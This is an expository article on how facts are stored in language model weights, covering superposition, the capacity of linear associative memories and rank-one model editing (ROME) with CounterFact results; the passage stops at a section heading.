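# How many dimensions a stored fact occupies in a language model, and how many facts fit

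## What a stored fact is, and four ways to measure its size

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model puts most of the probability on "basketball". The prompt does not contain that answer and the model cannot look it up while it runs, so the association must come from the weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Sanderson (2024) draws this inference from the same prompt in *How might LLMs store facts*. Here, "stored" means only that the model completes the sentence correctly with these weights and would not with suitably different ones.

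Such a fact can be described as taking up one direction, a subspace of many dimensions, a handful of neurons, or a small share of nearly every neuron. These descriptions are mostly compatible because they measure different things.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Most language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position a *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which Sanderson takes his figures, has 96 layers and a d of 12,288.

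Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector x by a matrix W_in, applies a simple non-linear function σ to each coordinate, and multiplies by W_out to get d numbers again. (Many models also add a constant "bias" vector at each multiplication.) The coordinates of the vector in the middle are the *neurons*. Row j of W_in contains neuron j's input weights, which determine what activates it, and column j of W_out contains its output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer, four times d. Its MLP layers together hold about 116 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

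Sanderson builds the Michael Jordan fact by hand out of these parts. The example assumes that the residual stream has one direction for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball, all nearly perpendicular, and that attention has already copied "Michael" onto the position of "Jordan". (A direction is a vector of length one, and the dot product with it measures how much of it an activation contains. A subspace of r dimensions is the set of all weighted sums of r independent directions.) One neuron has the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions as its input weights, and a bias of −1. Before σ is applied, its value is 2 − 1 = 1 for the full name and at most 1 − 1 = 0 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. If σ turns every negative number into zero, the neuron is active only for Michael Jordan. Its output weights are the basketball direction, so the layer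 adds "basketball" whenever the full name appears.

Sanderson himself warns that individual neurons very rarely represent anything as clear-cut as a single fact.

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation and tests a fact with a prompt that gives the subject and relation and leaves the model to supply the object. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an exact criterion for a single MLP layer. Each question is an input vector, the *key*, and each possible answer is an output vector, the *value*. The layer stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any wrong one. The gap between the right value's dot product and the highest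 wrong one is the *decoding margin*, so storage means a positive margin on every fact. The criterion depends only on the layer's outputs, so a layer can meet it with one neuron per fact or with every neuron contributing to every fact.

### Superposition

The standard explanation for the scarcity of clean neurons relies on a property of high-dimensional space. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used the word *superposition* for a network's use of this room to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as "the surname is Jordan". Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about superposition, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues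 acknowledged, and *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it directly in small networks.

Their introductory experiment trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere. A feature at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at about 0.31 of full strength, and the non-linearity has to filter that out. When features are sparse, the benefit of keeping more of them outweighs the interference because two are rarely active together.

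Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than a two-dimensional space can. Sanderson cites an estimate by a viewer, Nick Yoder, that 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion directions if the angle between every pair is within five degrees of a right angle, which means an overlap of at most 0.087.

Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results would apply to real networks, but some of the same geometry has since turned up there. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the input vectors of tokens in dozens of open models and found two groups of models. In one group, similarities between tokens cluster tightly around zero, as superposition would require. In the other, the average similarity typically lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of those models use a single matrix for both input and output tokens.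 This is fairly indirect supporting evidence, because the cut-off for "nearly perpendicular" is a rule of thumb and token vectors are not facts.

The 2022 definition also concerns features in a model's activations. *Facts* in the weights may plausibly be in superposition too, meaning that a layer stores more facts than it has neurons or dimensions, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Four measures

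*Weight rank* is the rank of the smallest weight change that adds the fact to a model or alters it. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is always an outer product $v k^\top$, a column vector times a row vector. Applied to an input x, it gives $v\,(k \cdot x)$, so it responds to one input direction, k, and writes one output direction, v. Let k be the vector of neuron activations that Michael Jordan's name produces, and v a residual vector that raises the score of "basketball". Then $v k^\top$, added to W_out, is about the simplest fact one can write into a layer. The editing method of Meng and colleagues changes a model's answer by adding a single term of this form.

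*Read-out dimension* is the number of activation directions that a linear decoder needs to recover the answer at a stated accuracy. An ordinary linear decoder for m possible objects is a d × m matrix. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) constrain this matrix to be a product AB, where A is d × r and B is r × m, so the decoder's output depends on the activation only through r numbers. The read-out dimension is the smallest r at which the decoder reaches the chosen accuracy. They read the activation at the last token of the object, in a sentence that already states the fact. The decoder therefore tests how a model represents an answer given in the text, which may differ from how it represents one that it recalls.

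The result also depends on both the data set and the model. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a 2026 paper on distinguishing reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts, one direction matched the accuracy of a 1,024-dimensional decoder to four decimal places. The paper claims an effective dimension of one for its 400 examples, but explicitly does not claim that the underlying subspace is one-dimensional.

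*Neuron count* is the number of neurons whose removal changes the model's answer by more than a chosen threshold. One way to remove a neuron is to hold its activation at zero while the rest of the model runs. The count can depend heavily on the threshold.

*Information cost* is the number of bits needed to specify the fact, or the number of parameters that hold those bits. Garcia and colleagues define a parameter version as the fewest parameters with which a given type of network can store *every* possible assignment of answers to keys. With K keys and V possible answers, there are $V^K$ assignments. A network that can store any of them needs at least $K \log_2 V$ bits in its parameters, or $\log_2 V$ per fact. A choice among three sports takes about 1.6 bits, and a choice among a thousand objects about 10. Answers that follow a pattern can need fewer bits, since the network can store the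 pattern. The number of bits per parameter that a trained model holds has to be measured.

### One rank, two very different facts

A layer with four neurons and a residual stream of three dimensions is enough to pull these measures apart. Take the key $k = \tfrac{1}{6}(1, 1, 3, 5)$, which has length one, and the value $v = (6, 12, -6)$. Neither has a zero anywhere. Their outer product is

$$v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 2 & 6 & 10 \\ -1 & -1 & -3 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

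Every row is a multiple of (1, 1, 3, 5), so the rank is one. Multiplying the matrix by k gives v: the top row gives (1 + 1 + 9 + 25)/6 = 6, and the other rows scale accordingly. All twelve entries are non-zero, and all four neurons contribute.

Now take one-hot vectors, which are zero except in one place: $k = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 12, 0)$.

$$v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

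The rank is again one, but the fact now sits in a single weight, and the third neuron is the only one whose removal erases it. One intermediate case has a one-hot key and a dense value, which gives a matrix with one non-zero column. Sanderson's basketball neuron is an example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 paper on splitting a network's weights into simple parts, treats matrices of this form as the true mechanisms of the 2022 toy model.

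So a fact can have rank one and still spread over every neuron in the layer, because neuron count depends on the choice of axes and rank does not. If we rotate the axes of the four-neuron space until one of them lies along k, the dense matrix has only one non-zero column. Rotating the residual axes as well can leave a single non-zero entry, and the rank is still one. In a real model, we can't freely rotate the neurons, because σ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

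The dense example also shows why the neuron count depends on the threshold. Neuron 4 supplies 25/36 of the output, about 69%, and neuron 1 supplies 1/36. An experimenter who ignores changes under 5% would count two neurons rather than four. If the same fact were spread evenly over 49,152 neurons, removing any one of them would have no noticeable effect, although removing the whole layer would destroy the fact.

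At the scale of GPT-3, a dense rank-one term changes all 604 million entries of W_out, but two vectors with about 61,000 numbers between them specify it completely. If the only open question is which of three sports the man plays, the answer carries 1.6 bits of information. These figures are compatible because the vectors k and v also serve other purposes, and other facts add their own terms to the same 604 million entries.

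### A triple, a subject or a relation

The word "fact" is also ambiguous. It can mean a single triple, everything the model can complete about one subject, or one relation across many subjects. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reviews research at each level. Meng and colleagues edit one triple. Mor Geva and colleagues trace how the early and middle layers add many of a subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Research on relations looks for one linear map per relation, such as a map that should take Miles Davis to the trumpet and John Coltrane to the saxophone.

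The measurements depend on the level. Sanderson notes that the output weights of his Michael Jordan neuron could include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 along with basketball. If v is the sum of the vectors for those three attributes, a single rank-one term stores three triples, but telling the attributes apart afterwards generally takes three directions.

The matrix that stores a relation can have a much lower rank than the number of facts in it. Suppose a thousand athletes have perpendicular keys of length one, and each plays one of three sports. Athletes who play the same sport share a value vector, so their rank-one terms add up to a single outer product. The sum of all thousand terms therefore has rank three, and it still returns the right sport for every athlete. Kowshik and Feucht give the rank of such a sum as the number of pairs it stores, which is correct when every pair has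 an independent value vector, but not when athletes share them. Read-out dimension is hardly meaningful for a single triple, because a decoder needs many subjects with different answers before it has anything to distinguish.

The claim that facts are one-dimensional is ambiguous, as a similar claim about features was. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the 2022 definition of a linear representation had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and scale with intensity. Features can behave linearly while occupying several dimensions, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) rewrites the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features. The claim about facts has even more possible meanings. It could mean that a rank-one change is enough to alter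 a triple, that one direction is enough to decode a relation, or that one neuron holds the answer. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so for each piece of evidence we need to ask which measure it bears on, and whether the thing measured is a triple, a subject or a relation.

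## Many rank-one facts in one matrix: the linear associative memory

A single term $v k^\top$ stores one fact, and a weight matrix has to store a great many. The simplest way to do that is to add the terms up. For n facts with keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the matrix is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

This is a *linear associative memory*, which takes a key and returns something close to the matching value by matrix multiplication alone. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the construction to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1972. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that one step of gradient descent also produces this matrix, up to scale, if W starts at zero and the training loss is minus the sum of the right answers' scores.

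In the theory, keys and values usually have the same length d, so W has d² parameters. In a real MLP layer, the key is a vector of neuron activations and is longer than the value. The reasoning below is easier to follow when W is square.

### Signal and cross-talk

To look up fact j, multiply W by its key. Every stored term responds in proportion to the overlap between its own key and $k_j$:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

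The term with $v_j$ is the signal, and the other terms are cross-talk. If the keys have length one, the signal equals the right value. If all the keys were also perpendicular to one another, the cross-talk would be zero and the memory would be perfect, but at most $d$ keys can be mutually perpendicular.

Suppose d is 1,024 and the memory holds 10,000 facts whose keys and values are random unit vectors. The dot product of two such vectors has a random sign and a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/32. The score of a candidate answer a is $v_a \cdot W k_j$, and each unrelated fact i adds the term $(v_a \cdot v_i)(k_i \cdot k_j)$ to it. This term is a product of two dot products, so its typical size is 1/1,024. Because the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The cross-talk in one score therefore has a standard deviation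 of about 100/1,024, or 0.1.

So the right answer scores about 1, give or take 0.1, and the wrong answers scatter around zero with the same spread. The highest of 9,999 wrong answers should score near 0.4. Perfect recall requires the right answer to outscore the wrong one in all of roughly 100 million comparisons. Under the approximation that Barnfield and colleagues use, $n^2 e^{-d^2/4n}$, the chance of even one failure is about 0.0004.

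The full output vector is much noisier than this. Cross-talk of about 0.1 in each of 1,024 perpendicular directions adds up to a vector of length 3.1, about three times as long as the signal, so the output points about 72 degrees away from the right value. The memory still works because little of the noise lies in any one direction, and the decoder compares scores only along the directions of candidate answers.

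### Exact outputs and highest scores

How many facts fit depends heavily on whether the output has to equal the right value or only has to score highest with it.

Storing each fact exactly, so that $W k_i = v_i$, imposes d equations on a matrix with d² unknowns, so d facts can determine every entry of W. With more than d keys, at least one key must be a weighted sum of the others. Because W is linear, its output for that key is the same weighted sum of their values, so the key's value can't be chosen independently.

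W can store many more facts if the right answer only has to score highest, rather than be output exactly. A random W ranks the right answer first among n candidates with probability 1/n. If we treat the facts as independent, it gets all n right with probability $n^{-n}$, which is $e^{-n \log n}$ (logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise). *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) compares this exponent with the d² adjustable numbers in W and concludes that n log n can grow in proportion to d². Each fact then uses roughly log n of the matrix's d² degrees of freedom, whereas an exact output uses d. For tens of thousands of facts and d = 1,024, that is about 11 degrees of freedom per fact instead of 1,024.

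Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues makes the claim precise for keys and values drawn uniformly at random from the unit vectors, with a distinct answer for every key. If d² is at least n times a large enough power of log n, then with high probability the plain sum of outer products ranks the right answer first for every key. In the proof, each margin between a right and a wrong answer has mean 1 and variance about 2/d + 2n/d², and it is unlikely that any of these margins falls below zero. The second part of the theorem shows that a matrix of rank m can hold on the order of m × d facts, again up to logarithms.

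Both conditions in the theorem matter. The keys can't all be perpendicular to each other, since there would then be at most d of them. The map from keys to answers has to be one-to-one, or the capacity may drop to around d.

To see why, return to the athletes and give 10,000 of them random keys in 1,024 dimensions, with only three sports to choose from. About 3,300 athletes share each sport's value vector. When we look up a basketball player, every baseball player adds the dot product of two keys to the score for baseball. That contribution is around 1/32 and not 1/1,024, because the two value vectors are now identical and no longer supply a second small factor. The total cross-talk has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which swamps a signal of 1. A cleverer matrix can't help much. W affects the three scores only through the three vectors $v_a^\top W$, or 3,072 numbers, and the rest of its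 million parameters have no influence on the answer. (The thousand athletes of the earlier example caused no trouble because their keys were perpendicular.)

This is a serious restriction because a lot of factual knowledge is many-to-one. For example, many athletes play basketball and many people speak French. The d² law is a better fit for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital. A non-linear layer avoids this restriction. When Nichani and colleagues trained small MLPs to map inputs onto 32 answers, the number of associations stored still grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

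### The sharp limit

Theorem 1 leaves a power of log n undetermined, and two papers of 2026 pinned it down. A rough argument already gives the answer. Cross-talk has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of n normally distributed numbers lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The right answer's score of 1 matches the strongest wrong answer when

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,n \log n}}{d} = 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{n \log n}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

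This is hard to prove because all the keys share one set of possible answers, so changing W to help one fact affects the others in correlated ways. Giorlandino and colleagues avoided this problem by using a *decoupled* model, in which each key has its own independent set of wrong answers. They first computed the limit of 1/2 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not rigorous. In simulations, the original and decoupled problems failed at indistinguishable loads.

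Since then, Barnfield and colleagues have proved the limit for the original problem, in a revision dated August 2026. Below a load of 1/2, some matrix gets every fact right with high probability. Above it, no matrix does, however one chooses it. Giorlandino and colleagues have in turn proved the limit for the decoupled model, so the two problems have the same capacity when W can have full rank. They also proved a limit for decoupled memories whose rank is a fixed fraction of d. For the original problem with restricted rank, they showed that the same load is achievable, but whether a matrix could exceed it remains open. (They disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, generated a first version of their proof, which they then checked.)

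For d = 1,024, the formula gives about 48,600 facts. Picking one answer out of 48,600 takes 15.6 bits, so all the facts together come to 0.72 bits per parameter. This ratio is the same for every d, because $n \log_2 n$ divided by d² at the limit is always 1/(2 log 2). A one-to-one map contains slightly less information because no answer can occur twice, which lowers the figure at d = 1,024 to about 0.65.

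The number of facts is probably an underestimate for a matrix of this size. The theorem describes the limit of large d, and capacity approaches that limit slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues tested dimensions up to about 500, and their trained memories stored more facts than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that replaces $2 \log n$ with $2 \log n - 3 \log\log n$, and a fit to their simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97 for $\log\log n$. With that correction, the capacity at d = 1,024 would be closer to 70,000 facts, though terms that the conjecture leaves unspecified could change this number.

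Assuming random vectors is a bigger idealization. Giorlandino and colleagues note that correlated Gaussian vectors give the same threshold as long as they vary in all d directions, because a different W can undo the correlations. But nobody has yet shown how the threshold changes for the clustered, heavily structured vectors in a trained language model.

#### How the best matrix differs from the plain sum

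The plain sum of outer products falls well short of the limit. It requires d² to be at least 8 n log n, which allows only about 13,800 facts at d = 1,024. A constant of 2 instead of 8 would be enough for a typical fact, but the signal fluctuates as well as the noise, so among tens of thousands of facts some have a right answer that scores unusually low.

To handle these unlucky cases, Barnfield and colleagues store all the facts as a plain sum on most of the coordinates and reserve a small block of coordinates for repairs. They then find the facts whose margin is too small and store each one again in the reserved block, with a weight that depends on how much margin it lacks. Near the limit, only a vanishing share of facts needs this repair.

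Trained memories reach a similar result less explicitly. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the wrong answers' scores in these memories still follow a normal distribution, as they would for a random matrix, and that only the right answers' scores have shifted. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, so their average has to be much higher to keep the lowest above the wrong answers' scores. In the optimal memory, the right answers' scores are close together, just above the expected largest score among the wrong answers.

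Another finding concerns the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

where the output directions $a_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the input directions $b_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each term. One might hope that a matrix full of facts would have a distinctive set of singular values, perhaps with a few large ones for the most important facts. At capacity, the theory predicts the opposite. The singular values of a full-rank memory follow a quarter-circle distribution, which is also what a square matrix of independent random numbers has. If the rank is limited to a fraction of d, the optimal memory keeps the top part of the same distribution and sets the rest to zero. This prediction, unlike the capacity, still rests on the replica method, but it matches the trained weights closely. So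 a matrix packed with facts can have the spectrum of pure noise.

Because the spectrum is truncated, the memory can also lose much of its rank and keep most of its capacity. At full rank it reaches a load of 0.50, at half rank 0.46, and at a quarter 0.31. For d = 1,024, a quarter-rank matrix can write to only 256 independent output directions but holds about 31,000 facts.

### A shortlist instead of a single answer

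So far, a lookup has counted as a success only if the right answer ranks first, which Barnfield and colleagues call *top-1 retrieval*. This is a natural requirement for the last step before a model outputs a token. Earlier in the model, the right answer may only need to rank near the top, because later layers can refine a rough result.

Their second criterion, which is *listwise*, compares the right answer's score with the average score of the k strongest wrong answers. If the right answer's score exceeds that average, at most k − 1 wrong answers can rank above it, so it must be among the top k. They use the average instead of the k-th score because the average leads to a convex optimization problem, which they can solve and analyze exactly.

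With k a fixed fraction r of all the candidates, the log n disappears and the number of facts can grow in direct proportion to d². The limit has a closed form:

$$\frac{n}{d^2} = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(1-r))}{r}$$

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Below this load, the criterion holds for all but a vanishing fraction of keys. The table applies the large-d formulas to a matrix with d = 1,024.

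| What the memory has to achieve | Approximate number of facts |
|---|---|
| Output equals the right value exactly | 1,024 |
| Right answer ranks first, plain sum of outer products | 13,800 |
| Right answer ranks first, best matrix of rank 256 | 31,000 |
| Right answer ranks first, best matrix of any rank | 48,600 |
| Right answer is in the top 1% | 129,000 |
| Right answer is in the top 10% | 258,000 |

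In the last two rows, the looser criteria let the matrix store more facts mainly by storing less about each. A shortlist of 1% of 129,000 candidates still has about 1,300 entries, and narrowing an answer to that shortlist supplies only 6.6 bits. Multiplying by the number of facts and dividing by the number of parameters gives about 0.8 bits per parameter, and the 10% shortlist gives the same.

### Facts in attention layers

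Attention layers also contain linear memories. Each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in the layer) multiplies the vectors it copies by a value matrix and then an output matrix, which together act as a single linear map.

Nichani and colleagues show how such maps could store facts without an MLP. Their construction sends each subject to the sum of its answers and each relation to the sum of the answers that occur with it. For the capital of France, the subject raises the scores of Paris and the French president, and the relation raises the scores of Paris, Rome and Madrid. Only Paris is raised by both. The lookup therefore uses two rank-one terms, one keyed by France and one by "capital". Removing the France–Paris term, a rank-one change, is still enough to delete the fact, because Paris then no longer scores higher than the president. The construction assumes that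 different relations never share an answer. When the researchers trained one-layer transformers on artificial facts, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total parameter count, and the models could use attention parameters in place of MLP parameters.

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, considers the rank of a whole database of triples. He represents the database as a three-way table with a 1 for every true combination of subject, relation and object and a 0 elsewhere. The table's rank is the smallest number of terms that add up to it, where each term is a product of one vector over subjects, one over relations and one over objects.

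His example has eight facts about where three people were born, where they live, and the currencies of Malaysia and Singapore. Its rank is only five. Two of the people live in the country where they were born, and a decomposition can use this overlap. One possible set of five terms includes "Astrid and Bernard, born in or living in, Singapore" and a correction term, "Astrid, living in, Malaysia minus Singapore", which is needed because Astrid was born in Singapore but lives in Malaysia. The smallest decomposition therefore doesn't split the database into individual facts. In a blog post that introduces this work, *Tensors and Factual Recall in Language Models*, Wong suggests that the number of facts may only be a proxy for some better measure of a database's size.

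Wong assigns a rank to an attention layer in the same way, by tabulating its output scores for every subject and relation. He estimates that this rank is at least the model dimension plus the number of heads times the inner dimension of their value and output matrices. To reproduce the table of facts exactly, a layer would need a rank at least as high as the database's.

In his experiments it didn't have to be. He trained tiny attention layers, with a model dimension of at most 6, on random databases of up to 200 triples. When he counted the highest-scoring token as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorized databases with a rank bound of 80. When he required the model to give the right answer a probability of at least 0.75, layers memorized databases with three to four times their own rank. At 0.95 the factor was between one and two, and at 0.99 the layers failed even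 on databases of lower rank than their own. The ranks here are bounds and estimates, since computing the rank of a three-way table is intractable in general, and the models are very small. Still, as we would expect from the contrast between d and d², rank limited how closely a layer could reproduce a database much more than whether it could give the right answers the highest scores.

In an extreme case given by Wong, n distinct points lie on a circle centered at the origin. The matrix of their dot products has rank two, however large n is. But each point has its largest dot product with itself, so setting the largest entry in each row to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the identity matrix, which has rank n.

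### Why the facts cannot be read off the matrix

A memory with d = 1,024 and 48,600 facts is a sum of 48,600 rank-one terms, but its rank is at most 1,024. Its singular value decomposition therefore has at most 1,024 rank-one terms, or about one for every 47 facts, so the singular vectors can't be the facts. Even if the numbers matched, the singular vectors would differ from the keys, because they are perpendicular to one another and the keys are not. A typical random key overlaps slightly with every singular direction, so looking up any one fact uses all of them.

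Other decompositions face a more basic problem, which is that there are infinitely many. Put the values side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and the keys as the columns of a matrix K, so that $W = V K^\top$. For any invertible n × n matrix R,

$$W = V K^\top = (V R)\,(K R^{-\top})^\top$$

The columns of VR and $K R^{-\top}$ are a different set of values and keys, and they add up to exactly the same W. A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. The identity matrix is the sum of two outer products, one for each coordinate axis:

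$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second split uses axes rotated by 45 degrees. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another also work if we scale their outer products by two thirds. We therefore can't tell from the matrix's four entries whether it was built from two facts or three, or which ones. When the singular values are all different, the singular value decomposition gives a unique split, but only because it requires perpendicular vectors, and the vectors of stored facts need not be perpendicular.

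Wong observes that if an attention layer has more rank than its database needs, infinitely many settings of its internal maps give the same facts. He expects many of these settings to spread one relation's answers over several heads. When a matrix is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, each fact's gradient is the outer product of its key with a vector that mixes the right value and the wrong values that currently score well. A fact's total contribution to the trained matrix can therefore still have rank one, but its output vector is now a mixture of values instead of the right value alone.

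If we know the key and the candidate values, however, we can test whether W stores a particular fact by computing $v_a \cdot W k$ for every candidate a and checking whether the right one scores highest. With 48,600 candidates, an unrelated matrix would have a 1 in 48,600 chance of passing, so a pass is strong evidence. If W is a plain sum, deleting or replacing the fact takes only one more rank-one term, as in the editing method of Meng and colleagues.

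The test needs the right answer as well as the key, because some answer gets the highest score for every key, whether or not the key was stored. In the memory with 10,000 facts, the top score is about 1 for a stored key and about 0.4 for a random one, so the two are easy to tell apart. Near capacity, right answers in the optimal memory score only just above the typical maximum of many random scores, so the top scores for stored and unstored keys are nearly the same.

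## What rank-one editing shows, and what it does not

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by adding one key–value term. People describe a stored fact as rank one in large part because ROME works on trained language models. Whether this success supports that description depends on how much of the success the algebra guarantees in advance.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

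ROME edits a single MLP layer, so the researchers first had to pick one. They used *causal tracing*, which runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

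Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual vector at layer 15 and the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

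In a further test, they kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed to their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. So the answer depends on something that the MLP layers in between add at the subject's last token.

The researchers proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector for the subject and add properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

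### The key, the value and the update

The first of ROME's three editing steps computes the key k\*, the vector of neuron activations in the chosen layer at the last token of the subject. These activations vary with the preceding text, so ROME averages them over 50 random snippets of two to ten tokens, each placed in front of the subject.

The value v\* is the vector that the layer should output for this key. ROME finds it by gradient descent, without changing the weights. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z until the model gives the new object a high probability. A penalty term discourages changes in how the model completes "{subject} is a", so that Michael Jordan remains a person while his sport changes.

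The last step writes the pair into W, the layer's output matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix, and C is the sum of $k k^\top$ over the keys the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the difference between the wanted output v\* and the current output for k\*, divided by a number chosen so that multiplying $\hat W$ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

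The matrix C limits the damage to other facts. Suppose keys have two coordinates, and ordinary keys vary much more along the first than the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k\* be (1, 1). If the added term used k\* itself as its input direction, an ordinary key (1, 0) would receive half of the change. ROME instead uses $C^{-1}k_*$, which is (0.01, 1), so that key receives about 1% of the change, while the new key still receives all of it. Of all changes that send k\* to v\*, this one causes the least total squared error in the outputs for existing keys.

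Although the update has rank one, it is generally dense. In GPT-2 XL, a single edit changes nearly all 10.2 million weights in the edited matrix.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a data set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", to test the method on statements to which a model would not already give a high probability. They scored edits in three ways. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one. *Generalization* is the same share measured on paraphrases. *Specificity* is the share of prompts about other subjects with the same original object, such as other physicists, for which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one.

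| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

These results are for old and small models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, dates from 2021. Fine-tuning installs the new fact as reliably as ROME does, but it also changes the answers for many neighboring subjects, which ROME mostly leaves unchanged. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL credited Pierre Curie with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in the same field as before.

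The scores compare only two answers and don't measure how strongly the model prefers the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the average gap in probability between the two answers was 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers found that ROME's texts fit the new fact better than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but were somewhat less fluent.

Rank-one editing also works outside transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model without attention or MLP layers. Each of its blocks has three projection matrices, and rank-one edits to any of the three scored well over a range of early to middle layers. Edits to the matrix that writes to the residual stream worked best, though their generalization dropped after about layer 43.

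### From editing to storage
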